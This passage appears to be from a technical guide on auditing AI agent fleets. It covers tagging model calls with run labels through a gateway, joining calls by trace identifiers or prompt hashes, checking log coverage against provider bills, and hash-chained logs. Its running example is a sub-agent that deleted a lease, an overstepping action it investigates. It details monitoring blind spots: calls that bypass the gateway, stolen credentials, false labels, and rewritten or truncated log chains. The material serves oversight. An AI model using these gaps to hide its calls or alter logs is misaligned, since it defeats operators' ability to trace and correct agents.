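The gateway program agentgateway supports both remedies. The lines below are adapted from the examples in agentgateway's *Invoice-grade attribution* and belong in the model's entry in the configuration file. They assume that at the start of each run, the storage company gives the agent a signed token containing the agent's name and the run identifier.

```yaml
auth:
  aws:
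    assumeRole:
      roleArn: arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/StorageAgents
      sessionName:
        expression: jwt.sub
finalTransformation:
  requestMetadata: '{"agent": jwt.sub, "run": jwt.run}'
```

Here `jwt` stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens, and `sub` is the token's subject, in this case `finance`. The `run` value is one the company would have to add to the token itself. With this configuration, a call from the finance sub-agent goes through these steps:

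1. The sub-agent sends its call and token to the gateway, which checks the token's signature.
2. The gateway asks AWS for temporary credentials for the `StorageAgents` role, with `finance` as the session name.
3. The gateway converts the call to Bedrock's format and adds the labels `agent: finance` and `run: tidy-0914`.
4. The gateway sends the call to Bedrock, where the log entry shows `assumed-role/StorageAgents/finance` as the caller and has both labels.

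If agentgateway can't work out a valid session name, it rejects the call before contacting AWS, but if it can't work out the metadata, it removes the whole metadata field and sends the call anyway. A developer who mistypes one field name could therefore remove the run identifier from every call in the fleet while the agents kept working normally. According to agentgateway, setting metadata at the gateway makes it mandatory, but this is true only as long as the expression that produces the metadata works.

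If the company doesn't set the session name, AWS's software generates a random one, and the log entries will differ from one another without identifying anybody. The documentation suggests opening a CloudTrail event after the set-up to see whether the caller's name is there. It would be wise to check the invocation log for the labels at the same time, and to repeat both checks after any configuration change.

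The reliability of the recorded values also depends on where the gateway gets them. An agent can write anything in an ordinary request header, so agentgateway advises against using headers for the identity that determines who pays. The same advice seems right for run identifiers. An agent can't alter a signed token without invalidating the signature, although it could use another run's token if it obtained one.

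The configuration above discards any metadata that callers send. The company could instead merge it with the gateway's metadata, keeping the gateway's value wherever both use the same key. Neither option covers InvokeModel calls, because their labels are sent in a signed header that this setting doesn't change. For those calls, the company would have the session name but no run identifier from the gateway.

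A run identifier in a session tag would reach the bill, but every distinct set of tags creates its own session and its own lines in the cost report. A fleet with thousands of short runs would fill the report with lines worth a few cents each.

On Vertex AI, agentgateway can add request labels to Gemini calls. A run identifier used as a label would count towards Google's limit of 1,000 values. If a provider's bill has no place for such a value, agentgateway recommends attributing usage within the gateway, for example with virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its users without revealing the provider's real key.

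### What a gateway log adds and misses

A gateway can keep its own log, and agentgateway writes an entry for each request it receives. The company then has a record of each call, even for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose usage reports contain only totals. The entries share a format, so an investigator could search once for `tidy-0914` and find the run's calls to several providers. A gateway can also be set to refuse calls that lack a valid identity, as agentgateway does when it can't produce a session name.

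Cloudflare's AI Gateway saves only the first five labels on a request, so a run identifier in sixth place would be lost. By default, agentgateway writes its log to standard output, the text a program prints as it runs, so a company using it needs other software to collect and store the log. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* that Google has also made its own Agent Gateway generally available.

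A gateway can log only the calls that pass through it. Calls may bypass it when a developer tests an agent with a personal API key, or when a team still runs an older agent that calls the provider directly. Calls made by agents that the provider hosts can bypass it too. If the company used Claude Managed Agents, for example, Anthropic's servers would run the loop, and the model calls between steps wouldn't cross the company's gateway.

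The company can make it harder to bypass the gateway. On AWS, it could let only the gateway assume the `StorageAgents` role and deny everything else permission to call models. It could also keep the API keys for other providers inside the gateway, where the agents can't read them. But these measures wouldn't stop an employee from opening a new account with a credit card and running an agent there, and neither the gateway nor the company's existing accounts would record that agent's calls.

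## How separate calls are joined into one run

Whoever investigates the missing lease needs every call that the orchestrating agent and its three sub-agents made for the manager's tidy-up, and no others. The provider receives these calls as separate requests, mixed with any others the company's account sent that night. It can't tell which requests belong to the same run unless the operator marks them or their contents show it.

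### What the provider can link by itself

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long agents work without human involvement and how risky their actions are. The researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, because Anthropic makes that coding agent itself. They also used data from the public API, through which thousands of customers run agents of their own design, but Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to group independent requests there into sessions of agent activity.

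The researchers therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy. Claude could read the conversation up to that point, but the researchers couldn't reconstruct how single actions combined into longer sequences. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers have no such figure for the API. Only 0.8% of the API tool calls appeared irreversible, but rating calls one at a time may miss a harmful run made up of harmless-looking calls.

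Anthropic calls for industry-wide research into privacy-preserving ways to link requests. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 again used Claude Code. Chocron and colleagues' tracing method relies on session identifiers, which an API like this one may lack.

Even a session identifier might not identify a run, because researchers use the word "session" in different ways. In *Talaria* (2026), a paper on serving large models to agents, a session is a single task. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a long-lived conversation that can include several tasks. It reports 1.42 million tasks in 948,400 sessions over two weeks on a large agent platform, or about three tasks for every two sessions. If the manager had used one conversation for Monday's tidy-up and Tuesday's, both would have the same session identifier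 under the second definition, and the investigator would still have to work out which one deleted the lease.

### Run labels and role sessions

The most direct method is for the operator to add a run label, such as `tidy-0914`, to each call in a shared client or at a gateway. This takes only a few lines of code, but that code must get the identity of each call's run from somewhere.

On AWS, the company can also open a separate role session for each run and put the run identifier in the session name. This requires one extra request to AWS per session and covers the calls that can't carry labels.

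A session name is less flexible than a run label, since a program that handles one task after another needs a new session for each. Session credentials also expire, so the software for a long run has to renew them under the same name. It makes sense to use both methods, because if a call has the tidy-up's session name but no run label, the company knows that some part of its software isn't passing the label on.

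### Trace identifiers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and includes its start and end times. Spans from the same piece of work share a trace identifier, and each normally also contains the identifier of the span that started it, so that together they form a tree. Part of the tree for the tidy-up might look like this:

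```
invoke_agent orchestrator
├── chat                        (model call)
├── execute_tool list_folders
└── invoke_agent finance
    ├── chat                    (model call)
    └── execute_tool delete_file
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which also defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation and the token counts. The operator's own software writes the trace, so unlike a provider's log, it can include the tool's execution.

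The company's agent framework may already create these spans, or a developer can add a library that does. The company then needs a system to store them. Because the spans go to that system and not to the provider, the Bedrock log will contain the trace identifier only if the software also copies it into the request metadata.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the replacement of the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in 1.37. OpenTelemetry says existing libraries should not switch to newer versions by default, so two agents in one fleet can use different names for the same field, and a search for the new name will miss spans that use the old one.

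In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository, and its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only announces the move. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. A company can still use trace identifiers to join calls now, because they belong to OpenTelemetry's general design and don't depend on the names of the AI fields. It will probably have to adjust some of its searches later.

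### Joining calls by their text

If nobody attached an identifier to the calls, an investigator can try to join them by comparing their contents. Codex, for example, begins each prompt with a copy of the previous one, and *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling model calls, treats this as typical of agents.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, used this to rebuild sessions from two hours of coding-agent traffic on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. The requests had no session identifiers, and the researchers didn't have the prompts either. They had a hash, a short fingerprint, of each successive block of 512 tokens. They treated one request as the continuation of an earlier one if it met three conditions:

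1. Both came from the same user.
2. Its turn number was higher by exactly one.
3. Its list of hashes began with the other request's entire list.

They then linked these pairs into chains and gave each chain a session identifier. Suppose the finance sub-agent's first prompt has 5,000 tokens and its eighth has 19,000. The first prompt would produce nine full blocks and the eighth 37, and their first nine hashes would match.

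The operator doesn't have to do anything for this method to work, and a provider could use it without reading anyone's prompts, which partly meets what Anthropic wants. But it requires a prompt or a set of fingerprints for every call. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to infer sessions from past requests as new ones arrive, because the records to search grow with the number of active sessions, but an investigator working afterwards has more time.

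Their success is consistent with Anthropic's statement that there is "no reliable way" to do this. Their traffic came from clusters that served only a coding-agent product, where software commonly adds to the end of the conversation without changing the rest. Anthropic's API customers can build agents that don't follow this pattern.

### Where the methods fail

| Situation | Run label | Role session | Trace identifier | Text matching |
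|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Missing unless software passes it on | Missing if the sub-agent signs in separately | Missing unless software passes it on | Usually a separate chain for each sub-agent |
| Retries | Two entries with the same label | Two entries with the same name | Two spans, if the library records each attempt | Two identical requests, and the next call fits both |
| Shortened context | No effect | No effect | No effect | Chain breaks |
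| Parallel runs | Works if each run keeps its own label | Works if each run has its own session | Works if each run has its own trace | Can mix up runs that begin with the same text |
| Several providers | Each has its own format, and some reports omit labels | AWS only | Works in the operator's own records | Each provider has only its own part |

Calls made by sub-agents are the hardest to join to a run. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents run inside one program, a developer can pass the run identifier along fairly easily. The identifier often gets lost when a sub-agent starts in a separate process, waits in a job queue or comes from another team. The company shouldn't ask the model to copy the identifier into the sub-agent's instructions, because a model can omit or alter text and the software around it already has the exact value.

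An ordinary programming mistake can also mislabel calls when runs execute in parallel. If a program stores the current run identifier in one variable that all its runs share, each new run overwrites the value, and later calls from the older runs get the new run's label. These calls are harder to find than unlabeled ones, which an investigator can search for, because they look normal.

Retries distort the count of steps. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may treat a slow response as a failure. Its software may then send the same request again, although the provider may have completed the first one. Both calls use tokens, so the cost is right, but a count of the agent's decisions would include one of them twice. A label with the attempt number would distinguish the two calls.

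Shortening a conversation affects only text matching. *Talaria* analyzes 445 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In 96.8% of the 5,270 measurable continuations, the request repeated more than half of the previous one. The median run had 11 calls, and so ten continuations. If the other 3.2% of continuations, the breaks, occurred at random, about 72% of runs of that length (0.968¹⁰) would have none. The method of Wang and colleagues would probably keep fewer runs intact, because it requires the whole previous prompt to reappear. But the breaks may be concentrated in the longest runs, where software has most reason to shorten the conversation, in which case more runs of ordinary length would stay intact.

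Zheng and colleagues found that agents reuse context across tasks and sometimes change it within a task, so even an unbroken chain of calls may join two runs or cover only part of one. The timing of the calls doesn't help much with identifying branches. When a conversation split into two continuations, calls from the two sides overlapped in only 0.225% of the pairs they examined. An investigator who expects sub-agents to make simultaneous calls could miss nearly all branches of this kind.

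### A minimal set of labels

The investigator could answer most of their first questions about a call with five labels. The finance sub-agent's execution is treated here as a smaller run inside the tidy-up and has its own identifier.

| Label | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| `run` | tidy-0914.finance | The execution that made the call |
| `parent_run` | tidy-0914 | The run that started it |
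| `agent_version` | finance-1.4.2 | The agent, with its instructions and tools at the time |
| `task` | T-20817 | The request or ticket that the run was meant to fulfil |
| `responsible` | P-0312 | The person who answers for the run |

In the earlier examples, all four agents' calls had the same `run` value, which is enough to add up the cost. The longer value also distinguishes two finance sub-agents in different runs, or two in the same run if the company numbers them. Because it begins with `tidy-0914`, a search for that prefix still finds every call in the tidy-up. The `parent_run` label is most useful when an agent hands work to another team's agent, which may format its identifiers differently.

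This set fits within Bedrock's limits. It uses five of the 16 permitted labels. Its longest key has 13 characters and its longest value has 17, against a limit of 256 for each. The other 11 labels could be used for the trace identifier, the attempt number and accounting labels such as team and environment. The five would also just fit within the limit of Cloudflare's gateway, provided they come first.

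The company has to decide whom to name in the `responsible` label before the run starts. For the tidy-up, it could be the operations manager who asked for it. But in the traffic Zheng and colleagues studied, automated activity started 35.8% of the tasks, so nobody had just typed a request. For a task like that, the company could name the person who set up the schedule, and it would have to update the label when that person changes jobs.

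The `run` label conflicts with AWS's advice to prefer keys with few possible values, because it has a new value for every run. The conflict is less serious because an accountant can total usage by team and ignore the run label.

Its advice to keep personal data out of the labels is harder to reconcile with `responsible`, since that label has to be traceable to a person. A code such as `P-0312` works if the company restricts access to the list of names more tightly and keeps it at least as long as the logs, because without the list the code no longer identifies anyone. Using a ticket number for the `task` label avoids a similar problem, since a short description like "remove files on Smith's dismissal" would reveal more than the name alone.

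### What one missing label costs

The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of all its calls, including those made by sub-agents. For example, in a tidy-up with shorter loops than in the earlier examples, the orchestrator might make 12 calls and each sub-agent eight. Every agent's first prompt has 5,000 tokens, and each response has 500. Each later prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, because it adds the model's previous response and 1,500 tokens of tool output and other additions.

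The earlier formula for resent conversations, np + dn(n − 1)/2, gives 12 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 66 = 192,000 input tokens for the orchestrator and 8 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 28 = 96,000 for each sub-agent. The costs below assume $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with no discount for caching.

| Agent | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 12 | 192,000 | 6,000 | $0.888 |
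| Marketing sub-agent | 8 | 96,000 | 4,000 | $0.464 |
| Engineering sub-agent | 8 | 96,000 | 4,000 | $0.464 |
| Finance sub-agent | 8 | 96,000 | 4,000 | $0.464 |
| Whole run | 36 | 480,000 | 18,000 | $2.280 |

If the finance sub-agent doesn't inherit the labels, its $0.46, about 20% of the total, isn't attributed to any run. A report on the tidy-up then shows a cost of $1.82, with no sign that anything is missing. The accounts are off by 46 cents, but the investigator is missing all eight of the sub-agent's calls, including the one that requested the lease's deletion.

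Caching would change the dollar amounts more than the finance sub-agent's share of the cost. Of the 480,000 input tokens, 84,000 are new and the other 396,000, or 82.5%, repeat earlier prompts. Wang and colleagues measured a similar level on Bailian, where requests could reuse over 80% of the stored computation. If repeated input cost a tenth of the normal price and storing it cost nothing extra, the run would cost about $0.85, and the finance sub-agent would account for about 22% of that.

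Real runs can be much larger than this example, where the average prompt is about 13,300 tokens. The median prompt was 25,000 tokens in the runs that *Talaria* analyses and 70,026 tokens on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied. On that platform, 5% of the sessions made 56.1% of the requests, so a missing label on one long run can matter more than missing labels on dozens of short ones.

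The investigator may still be able to link the finance sub-agent's eight calls to the right run. If the sub-agent had its own role session, the caller identity would show that it made the calls, and a session name that included the run would also identify the run. Otherwise, the investigator can search the logs for a distinctive sentence from the orchestrator's instructions to the sub-agent. Those instructions should appear in the orchestrator's log entries and normally reappear in the sub-agent's first prompt, so the search could connect the two even though text matching had placed them in separate chains. If the company didn't log prompts, the investigator would have only the caller identity and the times, which could fit more than one of that night's runs.

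## How complete a fleet-wide trail can be

The investigator could search a single log because all the tidy-up's calls went through one account in one Region. Suppose instead that marketing, engineering and finance at the storage company each have their own AWS account and run agents in two Regions. Bedrock delivers its invocation log only to a destination in the same account and Region, so the company has six logs. If the engineers also buy Claude directly from Anthropic and the marketers use Gemini on Vertex AI, the company has two more sets of records in other formats.

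A search of all these records may find no call in which an agent asked for the lease's deletion. Either no agent did, or the call is missing from the trail. To judge which is more likely, the company needs to know how much of its agents' activity the trail contains, which it can partly work out from its bills.

### Collecting the logs

The company could use an AWS template to turn on invocation logging in each of its six combinations of account and Region. CloudWatch can then copy the six logs into one account, following a centralization rule in which an administrator lists the source accounts, the Regions, the logs to copy and the destination. AWS's *Cross-account cross-Region log centralization* states that all the accounts must belong to the same AWS organisation, a group of accounts that a customer manages together. If the storage company bought a competitor, it would have to bring the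 competitor's accounts into its organisation or copy their logs some other way.

A rule that covers the whole organisation picks up new accounts automatically and adds the source account and Region to every entry, according to AWS's *Centralize and analyze logs at scale using Amazon CloudWatch unified data store*. The company needs those two fields because CloudWatch by default merges logs with the same name. A rule can also collect CloudTrail events, which may fill some gaps in the invocation log.

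The rule copies only entries that arrive after somebody creates it. If the company wrote its rule on the morning after the deletion, the night's entries would still be in finance's own account. Later entries can also fail to reach the central copy, for example in these situations:

- The company encrypts a source log with its own key, and the rule excludes such logs.
- The destination log already exists with different encryption settings, and the administrator chose to skip conflicts.
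- CloudWatch adds a suffix to the name of a log stream, which makes the name too long.
- The destination account reaches its limit on the number of log groups.

The originals stay in the source account, but an investigator who searches only the central copy won't see them. AWS recommends alarms for copying errors and for a sudden drop in the volume of copied data.

The rule copies only CloudWatch logs, not the long prompts and responses that Bedrock stores separately in S3. The central copy might have only a reference to the text of the finance sub-agent's longest prompts. The investigators need permission to read the original files, or the company has to copy those too.

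These rules don't reach other providers. The company has to export Google's logs itself and use a gateway log for its calls to Anthropic.

### A common format and a register of agents

A run identifier is in `requestMetadata` on Bedrock, in a header label on Vertex AI and in the gateway's log for calls to Anthropic. To search all three together, the company needs software that copies the identifier into a common field, and does the same for the time, account, caller, model and token counts. The company should also keep the original entries so an investigator can check whether something odd comes from the agent or from the conversion. If a Bedrock call also went through the gateway, it will appear twice, but the company should count its tokens only once.

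*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a log of exchanges between agents in which each record also has identifiers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it. If the company stored this log with its records of model calls, the investigator could see that the orchestrating agent had handed the finance folder to a sub-agent, even if the sub-agent's own calls had lost their labels.

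A log shows which agents made calls, but not which agents the company has. For that it needs a register. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) wants a register to show who owns each agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it authenticates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers should distinguish individual instances of an agent, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical sub-agents. The run identifier does this for the storage company, so each agent needs only one entry in the register:

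| Item | Entry for the finance sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Version in use | finance-1.4.2 |
| Owner | P-0107 |
| Approved by | P-0044 |
| Caller identity | StorageAgents/finance |
| Account and Region | Finance account, us-east-1 |
| Tools | List, read and delete files |

The owner maintains the agent and can differ from the person in the `responsible` label, who answers for a particular run.

The company can also compare the register with the log. An agent that appears only in the log probably started work without approval. If an agent appears only in the register, its owner may have retired it, or its calls may be bypassing the log. A register updated by hand will soon fall behind in a large organisation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities, such as service accounts and access tokens, for every human one.

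With the logs in one place, this CloudWatch query finds the tidy-up's labelled calls from all three AWS accounts and puts them in order:

```
fields @timestamp, @aws.account, @aws.region, identity.arn, requestId
| filter requestMetadata.run like /^tidy-0914/
| sort @timestamp asc
```

To search by agent, the investigator changes the filter to `requestMetadata.agent_version like /^finance-/`. To search by owner, they look up the owner's agents in the register and search for those. The register should include the date of each change of owner, or runs from before the change will appear under the new owner.

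### Two measures of coverage

Nian and colleagues propose formal metrics for auditability in general. For the completeness of a call log, a company can start with two ratios, which it calculates for each model and day:

- **Log coverage** = logged tokens ÷ billed tokens
- **Label coverage** = tokens with a valid run identifier ÷ logged tokens

A run identifier is valid if it matches one that the company's software recorded at the start of a run. This excludes labels such as `null`, which a faulty gateway might attach to thousands of calls.

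Suppose AWS bills the company for 1.2 billion tokens on one model in one day. The logs account for 1.08 billion of those tokens, and 972 million of the logged tokens have a valid run identifier.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log coverage | 1,080 million ÷ 1,200 million | 90% |
| Label coverage | 972 million ÷ 1,080 million | 90% |
| Share traceable to a run | 972 million ÷ 1,200 million | 81% |

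Of the other 228 million tokens, 120 million are missing from the log and 108 million are in log entries without a valid identifier. An investigator can still read those entries and may be able to link them to a run by caller identity or text. The only records of the missing 120 million are the bill and perhaps some CloudTrail events.

The 81% is a share of tokens, and the share of complete runs could be very different. The tidy-up in the costing example made 36 calls. If each call independently had an 81% chance of being traceable, only about one such run in 2,000 would be complete. But if the losses came from a few badly configured agents, about 81% of runs could be complete. It therefore helps to calculate coverage for each agent as well as for the fleet.

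### Why the bill is a useful check

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the evidence operators need for claims they commonly make, including that their logs are complete. According to the paper, operators should test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. The AWS bill suits this purpose because AWS counts tokens to charge for them, whether or not the customer turned on logging. The bill also includes calls to the endpoint that has no invocation log.

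The comparison has to count the same kinds of tokens in the log and the bill. A large share of an agent's input may come from the prompt cache. If 80% of the billed tokens came from the cache and the log didn't count them, the log would appear to cover only 20% of use even if it recorded every request. The company should compare ordinary input, cached input and output separately. It should also wait a day or two before comparing, because AWS can take up to 24 hours to show a cost.

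CloudWatch provides another set of totals. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, these include the number of calls and each model's input, output and cached tokens. The number of calls can reveal a gap that is hard to see in token totals, since a thousand missing calls with short prompts may add up to very few tokens. The count includes calls that failed after Bedrock accepted them, so it won't match the log perfectly.

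The metrics can also help explain a gap, because Bedrock counts its successful and failed attempts to deliver log entries. If failures rise, the fault is probably in the log's destination. If Bedrock made no attempts, logging was probably off.

### How far the bill can locate a gap

In the example, 10% of the tokens are missing from the log. The company can split the bill by caller identity and Region to see where they went. It might find this:

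| Caller identity | Region | Billed tokens | Logged tokens | Log coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorageAgents | us-east-1 | 700 million | 700 million | 100% |
| SupportAgents | us-east-1 | 380 million | 380 million | 100% |
| StorageAgents | eu-west-1 | 120 million | 0 | 0% |

Here the whole gap comes from one role in one Region, where somebody probably forgot to turn on logging. A loss of a few percent for every caller would point to failed deliveries instead.

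The company can't use the bill to trace the gap to a single call. AWS suggests joining the cost report to the log by request identifier, but the report lacks that identifier, so the company can compare only totals.

A small gap can go unnoticed in those totals. In the costing example, the finance sub-agent used 100,000 tokens in eight calls. If only those calls were missing from a day with 1.2 billion tokens, log coverage would be 99.99%, and the company would probably attribute the difference to calls around midnight that were logged on one day and billed on another. This check is good at finding an agent or Region that never appears in the log, but it can easily miss one lost run.

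A separate session name for every run would make a lost run easier to find. The sub-agent's 100,000 tokens would then appear on their own lines of the bill, with no matching entries in the log.

### Use that neither record contains

The 81% covers only the use that AWS billed to accounts the company knows about. If employees used another 300 million tokens through other accounts, the true share would be 972 million out of 1.5 billion, or about 65%, and the company's calculation would still give 81%.

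If an employee opened one of these accounts privately, the first trace of it could be an expense claim. Approved accounts with other providers are easier to deal with, because the company can compare its gateway log with each provider's usage totals. If Anthropic reports 200 million tokens and the gateway logged 150 million, a quarter of the company's Anthropic usage is missing from the log.

Most companies probably need to do this for several providers. Nudge Security, which sells software that finds the AI tools a company uses, found OpenAI at 96.9% of the organisations it observed and Anthropic at 94.5%, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). At least 91% therefore had both.

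Nudge Security also found its customers' agents on 15 platforms, including Zapier and Atlassian's Rovo. Among customers with any agents, the median had seven, and more than half had them on at least two platforms. Other organisations may differ. If a platform's vendor holds the account with the model provider, the agents' model calls appear in neither the customer's log nor its model bill. Many of the AI tools Nudge Security found connect directly to other cloud services after an employee clicks "allow", so their data never crosses the corporate network or a gateway. Even a platform that keeps a log may record the name of the employee whose access the agent used.

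Models on the operator's own machines generate no provider bill. The operator can count their tokens in the software that serves them, but it then controls both the log and the total it checks the log against. It is hard to say how common self-hosting is. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that Snyk, a security company, scanned 3,044 enterprise environments and found that open-source models made up 32.5% of deployed models. Some of these may run on a provider's machines, and companies commonly use them for supporting work such as searching documents rather than to drive agents.

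### What surveys show about agent logging

*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. In the survey, 45% of respondents had end-to-end session tracing, 43% had audit logging that included context, and 19% had none of these controls. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, and another 46% could do so in some. Of the organisations surveyed, 21% had a real-time register of agents and 32% had one that was less up to date.

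In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 15% of respondents had a defined owner for at least 76% of their agents. In the Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. The title slightly overstates the result, because a company that found an unknown agent in the past year may have none now.

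Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 43% of organisations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity. Many use more than one arrangement. The caller identity in a log entry may not distinguish these agents from other programs or from a person.

| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Responses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
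| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata | September and October 2025 | 285 | 28% can trace actions in all environments |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 15% have owners for at least 76% of agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 82% discovered unknown agents |
| Baron | Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 43% use shared service accounts |

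All four sponsors sell security products for agents and helped write the questions. The respondents were IT and security professionals who answered online, and the published methods don't mention random sampling. The wording of the questions also makes a large difference. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator, including 44% who only "somewhat" agreed. In the Strata survey, 28% said they could do so reliably in all environments.

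Two larger surveys also suggest that much agent activity goes unseen. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders and found that 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Of those whose companies had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

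These figures are shares of organisations or respondents, not of calls or tokens. A company that logs one of its 50 agents could truthfully report having audit logging, and would count the same in the surveys as a company that logs all 50.

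## Whether the records can be trusted

Suppose the storage company's log is complete, and one entry shows the finance sub-agent asking to delete the lease. The sub-agent's owner could still argue that another program used the sub-agent's credentials, that the labels are wrong, or that somebody edited the entry afterwards. To settle the dispute, the investigator needs to know where each value in the entry came from and who could have falsified it.

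### Where each value comes from

Bedrock writes the log entry, but some of its values come from the operator's software, and AWS can vouch only for having received those.

| Field | Where the value comes from | What it establishes | Who could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, request identifier, token counts | AWS | When AWS handled the call and how large it was | AWS |
| Caller identity | The credential, plus a session name that the operator's software chose | Which credential authenticated the call | Anyone who holds the credential |
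| Model | The caller's request | Which model the caller asked for | AWS, by running a different one |
| Labels | The caller | What the caller claimed | The caller, or software that adds labels on its behalf |
| Input | The operator's software | What AWS received | That software, for example by misreporting a tool's result |
| Output | The model, through AWS | What AWS returned | AWS |

The caller identity is stronger evidence than a label because AWS derives it from the credential, but it shows only that somebody used that credential. If an intruder stole the finance sub-agent's credentials, the log would correctly show `StorageAgents/finance` as the caller, and an investigator who stopped there would blame the wrong program. When credentials are shared, whoever made the call can also deny it by pointing to the others who had them.

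The company can check the identity against other evidence. Its own software should have recorded a run starting shortly before the call, and the source address in CloudTrail should belong to a machine that runs the sub-agent. If credentials expire quickly, a thief has less time to use them.

The signature on an InvokeModel call depends on both the secret key and the exact contents of the metadata header, so someone who intercepted the call couldn't change `agent: finance` to `agent: marketing` without invalidating the signature. But AWS doesn't check whether the labels are true, so a signed label is only a claim by whoever held the key, who could have signed a false one.

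An agent can less easily produce false labels if the gateway takes them from a signed token. The company can also search for entries in which the label doesn't match the caller identity. For example, if the label is `agent: finance` but the session name is `marketing`, at least one of them is wrong.

### Protecting the log after AWS writes it

If the finance department has its own AWS account, its agents' log goes there first, and the department's administrators may be able to edit or delete it, or turn off logging.

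The company can copy the entries to a separate account whose administrators aren't involved with the agents. It has to copy them quickly, because copying can't protect an entry that somebody has already changed. Write-once storage also blocks changes and deletions until a set date, and in its strictest form it blocks them even for administrators. The company should also limit who can change the logging settings and send an alert whenever anyone does.

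These measures don't let an outsider, such as the landlord's lawyer, check whether anyone has altered the log. To make that possible, the company could calculate a hash of each log file, list the hashes in a digest, and sign the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check the files against the digest. If somebody deleted a file, its hash would still be in the digest.

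A hash chain does the same for single records by linking each one to those before it. If r(i) is record number i and H is the hash function, the value stored with the record is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The chain begins with an agreed value, h(0). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function is easier to check by hand. Suppose that each record corresponds to a number, that H(h, r) is the remainder after dividing 31h + r by 997, and that h(0) is 100. Three records from the finance sub-agent would give this chain:

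| i | Record | Number | 31h(i−1) + r(i) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the finance folder | 412 | 3,512 | 521 |
| 2 | Delete the lease | 877 | 17,028 | 79 |
| 3 | Report that the job is done | 305 | 2,754 | 760 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will notice if somebody changes or removes record 2. If it is changed to "Delete an old draft", with the number 640, its hash should be 839, but the log still has 79. If it is removed, record 3 follows record 1 and should have the hash 504, but the log has 760.

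The chain doesn't expose every problem:

- **A cut at the end.** If somebody deletes record 3, the remaining hashes, 521 and 79, are still correct.
- **A rewritten chain.** Somebody who can edit the whole log can change record 2 and replace the later hashes with 839 and 392. The new chain is consistent.
- **A false entry.** If the software wrote "Delete an old draft" in the first place, it would have produced 521, 839 and 392 itself.
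- **A call that nobody logged.** If logging was off during the deletion request, the chain would have two records with hashes 521 and 504, and nothing would look wrong.

The company can make the cut and the rewritten chain detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to someone else, such as its auditor. An auditor who holds 760 will know that a chain ending in 79 or 392 isn't the original. This doesn't help with the false entry or the missing call, because the hash the auditor received would already reflect them. The company still needs to compare its records with the bill to look for missing calls.

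The toy function would be useless in practice, because adding 997 to a record's number leaves the hash unchanged. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

### A signed log of tool calls

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a hash-chained log for agents that work across organisations. A checkpoint outside the model examines each tool call and, if it allows the call, logs the requesting agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. The organisation signs each entry with the same key it uses to issue identities to its agents.

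This log would show that the finance sub-agent had called the delete tool, which Bedrock's log can't establish, but file names would appear only as hashes. The investigator could hash the lease's file name and look for a match, but couldn't read the names of any other deleted files from the log. The entries also don't yet include who delegated the task or a hash of the prompt.

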